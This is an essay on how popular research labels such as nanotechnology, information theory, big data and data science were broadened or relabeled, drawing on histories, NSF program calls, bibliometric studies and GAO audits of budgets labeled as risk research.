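Scientists at the Department of Energy were choosing among several new names for materials research. Eisler's history of that choice, *The Ennobling Unity of Science and Technology*, draws on the minutes of the department's science advisers and the papers of the chemist Richard Smalley. The department had reason to want a persuasive name, because a House subcommittee had considered cutting its budget in 1995 and politicians were asking what basic science did for the economy.

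The department had been doing the science for years. It supplied Smalley with lasers and other equipment as early as 1979, before anyone there called his work nanotechnology. By November 1999 its basic research office had listed examples of research connected to "nano" that it already supported. Eisler mentions in a note that another of the department's multi-agency efforts, on climate technology, also consisted partly of relabeled programs. Relabeling seems to have been an ordinary response to political pressure at the department, and nanotechnology was the label that became popular.

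The new name came with a promise of industrial benefits. Judging by Eisler's figures on who used the department's new nanotechnology centers, those benefits seem to have been slow to arrive. At a center run by two national laboratories in New Mexico, companies made up 6 of 189 users in 2007 and 20 of 354 in 2009. At the Molecular Foundry in California, companies were 11% of users in 2010 and academics were 64%. The money had built facilities that researchers wanted to use, so more than the name had changed, but the users were largely the kind of people the department had always served.

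Gallo (2009), in *The Discursive and Operational Foundations of the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, finds a similar continuity at NSF. Since its weak start in 1950, the agency had defended basic science by promising benefits to society and built its constituency by paying for research infrastructure. Gallo sees both habits in the nanotechnology initiative. If he is right, officials would probably have launched a similarly broad program under another name even without Drexler's book.

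### Drexler and Smalley

Drexler's supporters and the scientists got along fairly well while nanotechnology had little funding. Smalley, who worked at Rice University and shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), gave keynote talks at Foresight conferences in 1995 and 1997. He later acknowledged that Drexler's ideas had inspired him to enter the field. In June 1999 he told Congress, in language much like Drexler's, that nanotechnology would "revolutionize our industries and our lives".

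The relationship broke down after the government announced its program. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that nanotechnology, robotics and genetics could wipe out humanity. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of nanomachines that escapes from a laboratory, had a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies. Prince Charles expressed concern in 2003. Scientists who had just won a large public program remembered the public backlash against genetically modified food in Europe. "The research community needs to divorce itself from the lunatic fringe," the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block told *Science*.

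Smalley made the technical case against assemblers, most prominently in *Scientific American* in September 2001. His "fat fingers" objection was that, to control a reaction, an assembler would have to guide the atoms around the bond as well as the atom it was adding. This would require several manipulators, which would not fit in such a tiny space because they are made of atoms too. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would often bond to the manipulator holding it, making it impossible to release.

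Drexler replied in open letters, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between him and Smalley in December 2003. Drexler said his assemblers would have no such fingers and would instead bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as enzymes and ribosomes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out making most of the materials an engineer would want. Drexler replied that his designs used only mechanical parts to move molecules into place, with no enzymes or water. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-replicating machines.

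The exchange clarified both positions, but it couldn't settle whether assemblers are possible, because neither man could cite an experiment. Jones, who is not a follower of Drexler, observed in 2011 that scientists had largely left the details of Drexler's technical work unexamined. In 1989 an IBM researcher had spelled out the company's name in single atoms, which appeared to support Drexler, but Jones says this proved difficult to build on. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, a web page by supporters of assemblers, opens with the admission that "a great many technical challenges" stand in the way of showing that the idea can work.

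It is hard to say how many scientists agreed with Smalley. In *Time and Nanotech*, a letter to *The Scientist*, Phoenix wrote that some prominent researchers thought molecular manufacturing was unworkable, others thought it could work, and many were unsure. Phoenix wanted the idea to get more attention, so he had a reason to describe opinion as divided. The scientists who spoke publicly were overwhelmingly against the idea.

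In June 2003 Drexler complained that "work that scientists have been doing for decades is now being relabeled nanotechnology." *"NANO" A GIGANTIC LABEL*, which quotes him, adds that little if any of the new money was going to the kind of project he had in mind. Drexler was not a neutral witness, but the article also quotes Mark Ratner, who wrote an introductory book on nanotechnology. Ratner agreed that scientists were doing small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science and dressing it up with the name.

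Drexler's circle had already been changing its vocabulary for years. In 1998 Peterson wrote that "sexy terminology gets picked up by wannabes looking for funding", and predicted that her group would have to keep moving to new terms. The group first used "molecular nanotechnology" and then "molecular manufacturing". Drexler later adopted "atomically precise manufacturing", which GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) treats as roughly the same thing. The narrower names made the goal clear again, but no billion-dollar program offered grants under them, and anyone who used them had to begin by explaining how they differed from nanotechnology.

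### How recruiting supporters changed the aim

*How does a Grand Challenge become Displaced?* (2017), by Stine Grodal and Siobhan O'Mahony, follows five communities in nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005. They treat molecular manufacturing as a grand challenge, an ambitious goal that needs many groups to work together. Earlier researchers had mostly studied how people use rhetoric to rally others around such a goal. Grodal and O'Mahony studied what happens once supporters have joined and must act. They argue that the strategies that drew in supporters helped displace the goal.

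The sequence in Granqvist and Laurila's history begins with a vision grand enough to attract people who have no stake in the details. Foresight spread this vision through books, lectures and conferences, and welcomed science fiction that used the idea. Through most of the 1990s, American newspapers covered nanotechnology largely by reviewing novels. The public had therefore already heard of nanotechnology by the time officials wanted a theme for a research program.

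Advocates then recruit allies by connecting the vision to things those allies already want. Drexler offered environmentalists clean factories. White House staff offered physicists and engineers a way to catch up with medicine, and Congress a lead over foreign competitors. Each appeal was reasonable, but none required anyone to build an assembler. A legislator who voted for the program to help American industry would be just as happy with a better coating or a faster chip.

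The new supporters repeat the vision because it wins support. A pioneering physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that researchers seeking the presidential initiative had engaged in "hyping way beyond Drexler". Clinton's speech invoked the physicist Richard Feynman. Drexler had presented Feynman's 1959 lecture on arranging atoms one by one as the origin of his own idea. At this stage, the growing coalition appears to agree on a goal.

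In a sense, the coalition splits once there is money to spend. A laboratory with a three-year grant needs experiments it can finish in that time. Molecular manufacturing offered few of these, while polymer chemistry, surface physics and powder technology offered many. Scientists did the work they knew how to do, and agencies reported the results as progress in nanotechnology. In *Field mobilization and how little we know… #PhD*, a blog post on the study, Hudson (2018) wrote that the big dreams had been "cut down to size by short-term needs of funders/boosters".

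A field's goal can change this way without anyone planning it or lying. Suppose a small choir that sings Bach admits 200 new members who mostly know show tunes. The founders wanted a bigger choir and the newcomers sincerely like singing, but the choir's program still changes over time.

In *Field Expansion and Contraction*, Grodal (2018) studies the same field from the early 1980s to 2005 and explains why the founders did not stop this sooner. She distinguishes a field's social boundary (who belongs to it) from its symbolic boundary (what the label covers). Futurists and government officials were the core communities. Scientists, entrepreneurs and those who sold services to the field were peripheral and identified with it only weakly.

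According to Grodal, the core communities first widened both boundaries themselves, because a bigger field brought in more money and attention. The money attracted peripheral groups, some of which broadened the label further to make the field grow even more. Eventually the core communities saw a threat to their identity and their access to resources, so they tried to narrow the definition and used the narrower version to challenge newcomers' claims to belong. The peripheral groups kept using the label anyway, as did many of the executives whose firms had no nanotechnology capabilities.

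Granqvist and Laurila's material includes examples of these attempts to narrow the word. Foresight tried to restrict it to self-replicating machines again. Lane and Kalil, writing about five years after the initiative's launch, insisted that it did not cover everything small. Before these efforts, the same people had spent years promoting the word as widely as they could. The two core groups also wanted different narrow definitions, so they could hardly have enforced one together.

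Grodal's two studies share an author, a field and nearly the same period, so they aren't independent confirmations of the pattern. Scholars also disagree about which group had the power. Grodal describes scientists as peripheral to the field and seeking a share of its resources. Granqvist and Laurila describe them as an established profession that took over a word from outsiders and then expelled those outsiders. Both descriptions may be fair, since a chemistry department can be marginal to nanotechnology and still have far more standing in Washington than a small nonprofit in California.

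Even the Foresight Institute ended up with a broader goal. Futurists testified at a congressional hearing on nanotechnology's effects on society in April 2003, but they were absent from the government's main workshop on the subject that December. Peterson announced that Foresight would put more emphasis on the technology's benefits, and she and Drexler said that people would take Foresight seriously only if it talked less about self-replication. In 2005 Foresight adopted a new mission, "To ensure the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology", which almost any scientist or company in the field could have endorsed.

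### Was the word stolen?

Jones accepts part of a popular history of nanotechnology, in which visionaries invented the field and ordinary scientists stole the word to get grants, then produced little beyond products like stain-resistant trousers. He writes that funding gave existing fields "a clear incentive" to align themselves with nanotechnology, and he calls the result relabeling. He also thinks some popular accounts make a serious mistake by writing Drexler out of the history.

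What he rejects is the picture of a single body of scientists taking a single thing. The fields that came together under the label had their own histories, heroes and arguments, many of them older than Drexler's book. A. A. Griffith showed in 1920 that thin glass fibers are stronger than thick ones, which is a founding idea of nanomaterials. Arthur von Hippel was promoting "molecular engineering" in the late 1950s in terms very like those that later advocates used for nanomaterials. Block copolymers, the chemist's material, were already well understood in theory and in commercial use on a large scale. (They are also what makes the trousers resist stains.)

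According to Jones, people in these fields negotiated over the label and gained different things from it. Researchers in molecular electronics, which tries to make circuits from single molecules, had made exciting promises for decades and delivered little. The makers of fine powders for sunscreen had products on sale but no glamour. Sharing a name with these products made the promises of molecular electronics more believable, and the association made the powders more interesting. This helps explain why the label lasted so long even though few of the people under it worked on the same problem.

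Jones also describes a real change in the work. Physical scientists were coming to value making devices over testing theories, which he connects to universities' growing interest in patents and spin-off companies. Relabeling fit this shift, so some of what Drexler saw as old work under a new name may have been redirected, though toward patentable devices rather than assemblers. Jones warns that his observations are personal and not from a systematic study, so they don't show how much work was redirected and how much was only renamed.

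His argument is strongest on ownership. Drexler did not coin the word, and he did not found most of the sciences that later used it, so it is hard to see what anyone stole from him. The argument is a weaker answer to the complaint that the public was misled. People who had learned the word from *Engines of Creation*, or from a president quoting Feynman, could reasonably have thought that the government was paying for something like what those sources described. The contributing fields kept their own identities, and most researchers at the nanoscale went on calling themselves chemists or physicists. Many clearly did not identify strongly with the label. One physicist told Granqvist and Laurila, "It's nice to have something so broad that failure is not an option." Publication studies can test how far the fields grew together.

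Here too, the share of funding that went to core work depends on how core work is defined. The government never adopted molecular manufacturing as the goal of its program. Almost none of the $47 billion paid for core work by Drexler's standard, but a large part may have by the initiative's own standard, which required new properties at small sizes. Someone who calls the program diluted should say which goal they are measuring against, because the founders of a field and the funders who later adopt its name may never have wanted the same thing.

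### Money, scientific doubt and respectability

Scientific doubt about molecular manufacturing came before the funding boom, which helps to separate these two possible causes of the displacement. Most scientists who knew of Drexler's idea in the late 1980s dismissed it, long before there was a large American program to compete for. People with those doubts would have reviewed any proposal he made in 1990 to build an assembler. Molecular manufacturing would probably have received little public money even without the boom, and if Smalley was right, withholding that money was sound judgment.

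Scientists took up the name as funders became interested. The British definition of 1987 was part of a call for projects, and American scientists used the word more widely as federal agencies became interested during the 1990s. Doubt alone doesn't explain this, because scientists who thought the idea was unworkable could have kept ignoring it, as most had for years. Funding also explains why the definition was so broad. A program meant to revive physics, chemistry and engineering had to be open to researchers in all three fields, and a program to build assemblers would have been open to very few of them.

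Concern for respectability came later. Joy's article appeared three months after Clinton's speech, and public alarm about gray goo peaked in 2002 and 2003. These fears can't have produced the definitions from 1987 and 1999, although scientists were already wary of association with science fiction. But they help explain why scientists went from ignoring Drexler to denouncing him, and probably why the December 2003 workshop had no futurists. Jones says that such fears gave mainstream researchers a strong reason to argue in public that Drexler's vision was impossible. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it is a reason to give the number of denunciations less weight than the chemistry. Kaplan and Radin's *Bounding an emerging technology* describes deciding whose research counts as nanotechnology as "a highly political process", with consequences for funding.

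My reading of these dates would be only a guess if it claimed to say how much each cause contributed.

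## Information theory and big data: what a popular label does to a field's coherence

In the 1950s Claude Shannon, the mathematician who created information theory, saw psychologists, biologists and management theorists adopt his terms without working on his problem, as people in other fields later did with Drexler's. Shannon was in a stronger position than Drexler because his colleagues accepted his mathematics and his field's main journal printed his complaint. Information theory also kept much of its coherence, which is the degree to which people working under one label share problems, methods, standards and literature.

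### Shannon and Elias

Information theory, which Shannon published in 1948, measures how much uncertainty a message removes, regardless of what the message means. A fair coin toss carries one bit of information. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the receiver can usually guess the result, so a toss carries only about 0.47 bits on average. (The general formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome.) Shannon's central theorem is that every noisy channel, such as a crackling telephone line, has a capacity. A sender can transmit at any rate below it with as few errors as they like by encoding the data in long enough blocks. A crude code sends every bit three times and lets the receiver take the majority, but this cuts the rate to a third. Shannon proved that much better codes exist, but his proof gave almost no clues about how to build them (Gallager, 2008, *Peter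 Elias*).

Information theory quickly became famous. *TMI*, a chapter of Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography of Shannon, describes a 1953 feature in *Fortune* that compared the theory to relativity and quantum mechanics. Shannon had read a draft and asked for "a much more modest and realistic view", but the comparison stayed in. Other authors applied the theory to birdsong. Soni and Goodman write that invoking it was often "a shortcut to research funding", but they give no figures, so their claim that relabeling took place is only an assertion.

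Pierce (1973), an engineer who knew the early field well, judged in *The Early Days of Information Theory* that most papers published on the subject through 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work. He thought the theory was so new that many of the first people to write about it did not understand it, which is a kinder explanation than the pursuit of grants.

In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' professional group on information theory, asked its members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics or keep to radio and wires. Shannon answered in a 1956 editorial, "The Bandwagon". He expected many of the theory's concepts to prove useful in other sciences, but he objected to people using them without first showing that they applied. The theory's "hard core" was a branch of mathematics, so a psychologist had to show by experiment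 that it applied to minds, and could not simply translate words from one subject to the other. Shannon also warned that the field's "somewhat artificial prosperity" could collapse overnight once people saw that a few exciting words did not solve all their problems.

He directed most of his demands at his own colleagues. He told them that the subject had been sold, "if not oversold", and that they should do research instead of explaining the theory to others. He wanted authors to submit only their best work, after careful criticism, because a few first-rate papers were worth more than many half-finished ones.

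Peter Elias, an information theorist at MIT, treated the same problem with more humor. In *Two Famous Papers*, Elias (1958) described two imaginary papers that he said many authors had written under many titles. In one, "Information Theory, Photosynthesis and Religion", the author notices that psychology, or genetics, or business organization, also deals with noise, codes and entropy. He announces that he has put psychology on a sound scientific basis and leaves the details to the psychologists. Elias suggested that such an author find a competent psychologist and spend several years learning from them and teaching them. This advice is an example of redirecting. Elias jokingly warned that the author might get stuck on problems whose only merits were that they were very important, unsolved, and in need of people from both fields.

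The other imaginary paper has a title three lines long and concerns a radar problem that is interesting, and hard, because it is nonlinear. The author substitutes an easier linear problem, applies a great deal of mathematics to it, and gets results that others had obtained years before. He is a technically skilled insider, and a keyword search would classify his paper as information theory. Elias evidently thought that established members could fill a journal with useless work as easily as newcomers could.

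Gallager, who was Elias's doctoral student and admired him, says Elias's editorial gave reviewers "the needed backbone to reject papers of no merit". He denies that Elias wanted to keep the field narrow. Elias worked with Noam Chomsky on the theory of grammar, and he had helped found *Information and Control*, a journal with a somewhat broader scope, where researchers could send serious but speculative ideas instead.

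Soni and Goodman write that "The Bandwagon" and similar editorials had their intended effect, but nobody seems to have compared submissions or rejections before and after. Another good explanation for why the field held together is that its researchers came to share a technical problem. In 1955, before the editorials, Elias published a proof that for a simple kind of noisy channel the best possible code is not much better than an average one. According to Gallager, this changed the main question from which code performs best to which codes a machine can decode with little computation. Researchers could then compare their answers by error rate, speed and the amount of computation required. Reaching Shannon's limit in practice took about 40 years, and people who wanted only the field's vocabulary had little reason to work on that.

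Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, is a useful comparison because it began at the same time as information theory and partly in the same place. Its founder, Norbert Wiener, welcomed applications to brains, ships and societies. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, David Auerbach's 2017 review of a history by Ronald Kline, argues that information theory outlasted cybernetics chiefly because it remained a technical framework, while cybernetics was a looser program across many disciplines. Cybernetics began to fade by the end of the 1960s despite government funding. Kline himself attributes the decline to the deaths of its leaders and the weaker sympathy of younger researchers, and two fields are too few to show which explanation is right. Auerbach also thinks that Wiener's ideas survived without the label in several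 other fields, including neuroscience and AI.

### The big data initiative

Information theory became fashionable without a large government program in its name, but big data had one. On 29 March 2012 the White House announced a Big Data Research and Development Initiative, in which six federal departments and agencies made more than $200 million in new commitments. The press release, *Obama Administration Unveils "Big Data" Initiative* (2012), presented the initiative as a response to advisers who had said the government was spending too little on technologies for handling large amounts of data.

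The items in the release varied widely in how new they were. The Department of Energy put $25 million into a new institute for managing data on its supercomputers, and the Defense Department's research agency planned to spend about $25 million a year for four years on software for analyzing data. NIH's main item was that a collection of human genetic data was now free to use on Amazon's servers, and the Geological Survey's was the latest round of grants from an existing center. The Defense Department as a whole counted about $250 million a year as big data, but only $60 million of that was available for new research projects. The other $190 million presumably paid for work already under way. Some of that work may have been what the initiative was for, so the figure doesn't show that the department misdescribed it.

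The same year, NSF and NIH issued a joint call, *Core Techniques and Technologies for Advancing Big Data Science & Engineering (BIGDATA)* (2012), which offered up to $25 million for 15 to 20 projects. It defined big data as "large, diverse, complex, longitudinal, and/or distributed data sets" from any digital source "available today and in the future". Because of the "and/or", a data set needed only one of these qualities. A survey that followed 500 people for ten years would have qualified as longitudinal, even though its data would fit on a laptop. The funders also required applicants to begin their titles with "BIGDATA".

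NSF limited the program with a rule about methods. Its *BIGDATA Webinar* (2012) told applicants that the call was unsuitable for proposals that mainly applied existing methods to one science's data, or that built software on existing techniques. If reviewers enforced the rule, a biologist could not get money just by calling an ordinary genetic analysis big data. The second call, NSF's *Critical Techniques and Technologies for Advancing Big Data Science & Engineering (BIGDATA)* (2014), also tightened the definition of the data.

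| | 2012 call | 2014 call |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of big data | Large, diverse, complex, longitudinal "and/or" distributed data | Data that challenge existing methods because of size, complexity or speed of arrival |
| Outside the scope | Mainly applying existing methods, or building tools on existing techniques | For general methods, scaling up an existing method, unless the scaling technique is itself highly innovative |
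| Money | Up to $25 million | Up to $23 million per fiscal year |
| Expected awards | 15 to 20 | 23 to 30 |

Under the new definition, the survey of 500 people would probably not have qualified. The 2014 call also had a separate category for applications, which did allow researchers to scale up existing methods for larger or more complex data. These projects had to bring together specialists in the method and in the application (a statistician and a biologist, for instance), and developing or better understanding a technique had to be a major goal. NSF expected the part of the agency responsible for the application, such as biology, to pay a substantial share, so officials there had to want the project enough to fund it from their own budget.

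By 2018, NSF was requiring all applicants to explain which aspect of big data motivated their research. That is a weaker test, because applicants can satisfy it by rewriting the opening paragraph. NSF may have added these rules because it had received too many relabeled proposals, but we can't tell that from changes in the call alone.

NSF ended its BIGDATA program in 2019, after about seven years, and chose "data science" as the label's successor. In a letter to researchers, the agency said it would hold no more BIGDATA competitions because data science was now "a discipline in its own right", and it directed applicants to larger programs under the heading "Harnessing the Data Revolution".

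In business, "AI" succeeded "big data" as the popular label. Rowe (2017), in *AI Has Replaced Big Data As the Buzzword of the Moment*, reported a count by the research firm CB Insights of terms used in ten years of earnings calls at more than 6,000 public companies. Talk of AI had overtaken talk of big data and far exceeded its earlier level. The count measures what executives told investors and is little evidence of what happened in laboratories. O'Reilly's *Rebranding Data* goes further, arguing that "predictive analytics", "big data", "data science", "machine learning" and "AI" are very much the same thing under successive names. This is an assertion by someone who knows the industry, and testing it would require following the same teams across the changes of name to see whether their work changed too.

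Lyu and Costas (2021), in *Studying the characteristics of scientific communities using individual-level bibliometrics*, compared authors of big data papers with authors of AI papers. The big data community grew and attracted new authors every year, and those authors tended to have been publishing for longer than their counterparts in AI. Relabeling would produce this pattern, because only researchers with existing work can rename it, but so would experienced researchers changing topic or the field recruiting fewer students. Lyu and Costas also found that big data authors concentrated more on their topic than AI authors did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if most of them had used the phrase just once to attract funding.

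### Whether data science was only a new name for statistics

The sharpest complaints about relabeling came from statisticians, who thought that other people were getting money and credit for statistics by calling it data science. Donoho (2017) took up the question in *50 Years of Data Science* after the University of Michigan announced a $100 million Data Science Initiative that would hire 35 faculty members. The university's description of data science sounded to him like applied statistics. Irizarry (2015), in *20 years of Data Science*, highlighted a passage from Donoho that had resonated with academic statisticians. In it, Donoho said that their old activities "are claimed to be bright shiny new" and that "upstarts and strangers" were carrying them out.

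Donoho disputed two common reasons for thinking that data science was new. The first was the size of the data. He answered that statisticians had been handling census records, at roughly the scale of today's big data, for over 200 years. The second was that data scientists had skills that statisticians lacked, such as using Hadoop, a system for spreading a computation over many computers. Donoho thought these skills mostly helped people cope with large computer clusters and did little to help them draw better conclusions from data.

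He thought the label could still describe a real field, and he proposed a broader one with six divisions: exploring and preparing data, transforming it, computing with it, modeling it, visualizing it, and studying how data analysts work. He argued that academic statistics had concentrated too much on modeling, and that the statistician John Tukey had called for a wider field as early as 1962. He also credited machine learning researchers with a practice that statisticians had neglected, in which teams compete to make predictions on a shared data set and a referee scores them on data they have not seen.

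In Simply Statistics' *Thoughts on David Donoho's "Fifty Years of Data Science"* (2017), the biostatistician Roger Peng developed the case that data science was new. He agreed that statisticians did all six kinds of work, but added that "we do not teach most of them". Courses in computing and visualization were usually optional, and he believed a current doctoral textbook would look much like the ones Tukey's generation had used. If he was right, a data science degree that required those courses would have been a new kind of training, even if all its content was familiar to practicing statisticians.

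Karl Broman, another statistician, changed his mind about the name "data science". In 2013 he wrote that data science was just statistics, since physicists who do mathematics don't call it "number science". In the same post, he warned that statisticians who refuse to count some kinds of data analysis as statistics leave no room for innovation. In 2016 he published *I am a data scientist*. A narrow definition of an old label can thus push people toward a new one, even without grant money.

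Both sides argued from long experience, and neither measured how much of data science was renamed statistics. Someone could measure this by comparing course requirements, or the methods in the same researchers' papers before and after they adopted the new name. The answer would probably differ between new degree programs and renamed statistics departments.

### How researchers measure coherence

Researchers who want to measure a field's coherence must first decide which papers belong to it, usually by searching for keywords. A search for "nano", however, also finds papers that mention nanoseconds or sodium nitrate, whose formula is NaNO₃. Searching only for the label also picks up relabeled work and misses work by researchers who avoid the label. One remedy is to run a second search for the vocabulary of the founding problem and see how much the two sets of papers overlap. If only 20 of every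 100 labeled papers use that vocabulary, the label also covers a lot of other work.

Co-authorship shows who works together. The researcher assigns each author to a discipline, often by department, and counts the papers whose authors come from more than one. That count must be compared with what chance would produce. If a field had equal numbers of chemists and physicists, and they chose co-authors at random, half of all two-author papers would combine the disciplines. If only 5% do, the two groups mostly work apart.

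Citations show which researchers read, or at least acknowledge, one another's work. A computer program sorts papers into clusters whose members cite one another heavily, and the researcher counts the references that go from one cluster to another. If two clusters are the same size and 95% of references stay inside their own cluster, the excess over random citation, which would keep 50% inside, is 45 percentage points. The excess, which network researchers call modularity, is high when the label covers separate literatures. Researchers have applied similar methods to AI safety and AI ethics.

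The best-known application to nanotechnology is *Multidisciplinarity, Interdisciplinarity, and Patterns of Research Collaboration in Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* (2004), by Joachim Schummer, a philosopher of chemistry. He examined co-authorship in more than 600 papers published in "nano journals" in 2002 and 2003, and compared it with collaboration in ordinary disciplinary research. Many disciplines were present, but he found no unusual degree of collaboration between them. He concluded that the field consisted of several largely single-discipline fields that "hardly share more than the prefix 'nano'".

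Schummer's measurements contradict the hope that a common name would bring the disciplines together. But they were early, and a collaboration that began with the national initiative might have produced few papers by 2003. Departments are also a rough guide to what people know, since a chemist who has spent years learning physics still counts as a chemist. And the separation Schummer measured is different from relabeling, because five groups could all have changed their experiments for the new money and still never have worked together.

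How interdisciplinary a field appears can depend on the measure used. *How Cross-disciplinary Is Bionanotechnology?* (Rafols and Meyer, 2007) examines research on molecular motors, the proteins that move things around inside cells. Scientists in this specialty drew on many disciplines in their references and instruments, but their own departments and training were less varied. A study of affiliations alone would have missed much of that exchange between disciplines. The finding suggests that parts of a loose field can be coherent, but it doesn't show that nanotechnology as a whole is, because molecular motors are a small specialty with a shared object of study.

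### Two theories of growth

In *Legitimating Nascent Collective Identities* (2011), Tyler Wry, Michael Lounsbury and Mary Ann Glynn argue that growth can undermine the legitimacy of a new group of entrepreneurs as well as build it, which would make Schummer's result a cause for worry. Other scholars had commonly assumed that a group gains legitimacy as it gains members. Wry and colleagues argue that new members also bring practices that don't fit, and outsiders can no longer tell what the group is. They think a group does better if its members tell a clear story about its purpose and core practices, along with a "growth story" that explains why the newcomers belong. Their argument is theoretical and concerns companies, so applying it to science is an extrapolation. The nanotechnology executives who hedged because they expected the label to lose its value behaved roughly as the argument would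 lead one to expect.

Rip and Voß are more relaxed about vagueness. In their account, umbrella terms serve two purposes. A term's large promise attracts resources, which new research fields can then use productively for their own purposes. The term also pushes scientists to consider whether their work is relevant to society, because policymakers can ask what became of the promise. On this view, nanotechnology did not have to become a single discipline. It worked if it paid for good chemistry and physics and made chemists think about uses. Big data fits this account fairly well, since NSF credits the program with helping to form data science and later retired the name.

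The two theories partly concern different audiences. A confused identity is a real problem for customers, students and legislators, who want to know what people under a label do. A program officer who reads every proposal can manage with a vague label. The theories do conflict over whether the promise continues to influence the researchers funded because of it. Rip and Voß expect that it will, to some extent. But newcomers can replace the original aim with their own, as they did in nanotechnology, and then policymakers have nothing definite to hold them to. The pressure that Rip and Voß describe therefore depends on how well someone can check the work against the promise.

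### When a growing field stays coherent

Joan Fujimura's *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988) describes how many laboratories rushed into research on oncogenes and ended up with more in common. Oncogenes are genes that can turn a normal cell cancerous when they mutate or become too active. She defines a scientific bandwagon as large numbers of people, laboratories and organizations quickly committing their resources to one approach to a problem.

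She argues that this bandwagon carried a "standardized package" of a theory and a set of methods. The theory was that many different cancers have a common origin in changes to normal genes, which gave virologists, geneticists and tumor researchers a reason to see their separate problems as connected. The methods were recombinant DNA technology, which is used to cut, copy and transfer genes. A laboratory could learn these methods, apply them to the cells it already studied and produce results that other laboratories could use. People joined partly for the money and careers, as they did in nanotechnology, but they had to change their laboratory work to join.

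Fujimura used qualitative methods, and she did not measure coherence with citations or compare oncogene research with a bandwagon that lacked shared tools. Her case shows how growth can unite a field, but not how often it does. A united field can also be wrong. If the oncogene theory had failed, many laboratories would have failed together, and funders would have had fewer alternatives.

A little arithmetic gives the condition under which growth preserves coherence. Suppose a field has N researchers, and a share q of them use its common methods. Each of these can teach r newcomers a year, and g newcomers arrive each year for every researcher already there. The field can then teach rqN of its gN newcomers, which is a share of rq/g (or all of them, if there are places to spare). The overall share q holds steady or rises only if at least the same share of newcomers learn the methods. That requires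 rq/g ≥ q, or

g ≤ r

The share of a field's researchers who know its common methods falls if the field grows faster than each of those researchers can train newcomers. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 800 of whom know the methods and can each train one newcomer every four years. Together they can train 200 people a year. If 250 newcomers arrive in a year, 200 learn the methods and the share stays at 80%. If 1,000 arrive, the share drops to 50%, and the chance that two researchers picked at random both know the methods falls from about 64% to 25%.

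This calculation holds only if newcomers want to learn the field's methods. They will if the label is useless to them otherwise, as "information theory" was to anyone who wanted to publish a new code without knowing the methods. If they can get the same grant by changing a title, even slow growth will lower the share of researchers who know the methods. So a field needs both enough teachers and a reason for newcomers to learn.

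Standard kits and protocols raise r, which is how oncogene research could absorb so many laboratories so quickly. Strict reviewers, like those Shannon and Elias asked for, lower g, at least in a field's own journals. NSF's 2014 rule on applied projects was meant to raise r by giving each newcomer to big data methods a collaborator who already knew them. A definition by size, like the British one for nanotechnology in 1987, neither raises r nor lowers g, because a laboratory can satisfy it without learning anything from anyone else who uses the label.

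## What audits of labeled budgets found, and what that did to policy

Legislators learn how much research a label covers mostly from budget totals, and they rarely check who cites whom. In the US government, many of these totals come from crosscut budgets, which add up what separate agencies report spending on one theme. For a few of these budgets, auditors have read the descriptions of the projects behind the total.

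### How agencies build a crosscut budget

The nanotechnology initiative has no budget of its own, so officials calculate its total only after Congress has funded each agency, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Nanotechnology* (2008), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that White House budget analysts checked totals for each category of research but not individual projects. Whether a project counted therefore depended mostly on program managers at the agencies.

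If agency 1 spends B₁ on research and counts a share s₁ of it, and so on for n agencies, the total is

T = s₁B₁ + s₂B₂ + … + sₙBₙ

The total rises when agencies spend more or when they count a larger share of their research as nanotechnology. Suppose an agency spends $500 million a year on research and counts 4% of it as nanotechnology, which comes to $20 million. The next year its budget grows to $510 million and its staff count 6%. The agency now reports $30.6 million, an increase of 53%. Only $400,000 of the increase comes from the larger budget. The total would be the same whether the other $10.2 million was new nanotechnology research that replaced something else or the same polymer chemistry counted under a looser reading of the definition.

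A total can also grow because another agency starts reporting. Between 2004 and 2007, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) paid for 15 studies of nanomaterial safety out of its operating funds. It had no research budget for nanotechnology, so the official total left them out. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012), a second audit, notes that the annual figures included the FDA only from fiscal year 2009. Some of the spending the FDA added that year may have been for work it was already doing.

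Crosscut budgets can miss research too. In 2010 three agencies committed $131.2 million of economic stimulus money to nanotechnology. NSF included its share in the annual figures, but NIH and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did not. For one year the FDA reported the money it had committed to projects, and for the next it reported the money it had authority to spend, which can differ. Anyone who compares two years of a crosscut budget has to check whether the agencies counted the same thing in both.

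### An audit of research on nanotechnology's risks

Research on the risks of nanotechnology is the closest precedent for AI safety, because it was a small program inside a much larger effort to develop the technology. Some engineered particles are small enough to enter cells, and some may cross from the blood into the brain. For fiscal year 2006, the National Nanotechnology Initiative reported $37.7 million in research on environmental, health and safety risks, about 3% of its total. The category was for work whose "primary purpose" was to understand and address those risks.

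Some senators already distrusted the figures and asked for an audit in a letter quoted in Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Requests GAO Review of NNI*. They wrote that they had expected the initiative to give adequate attention to risk, were "extremely concerned that this has not happened", and could not tell how much money risk research was getting.

GAO's staff examined all 119 risk projects at the five agencies that accounted for 96% of the reported money. They read abstracts and grant applications, discussed doubtful cases with the agencies, and changed their ratings where the agencies could support the original label. They concluded that 22 projects (18%), which had received $6.5 million of the $37 million reported, were not mainly about risk. NSF had funded 20 of the 22, and these accounted for 30% of the money it had reported as risk research.

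Many of the 22 projects applied nanotechnology to an environmental problem. They developed filters for water and gases, methods for cleaning contaminated soil, and sensors that detect toxic gas in workplaces. A better water filter may protect people's health, but inventing one doesn't help a regulator determine whether the particles in it are poisonous.

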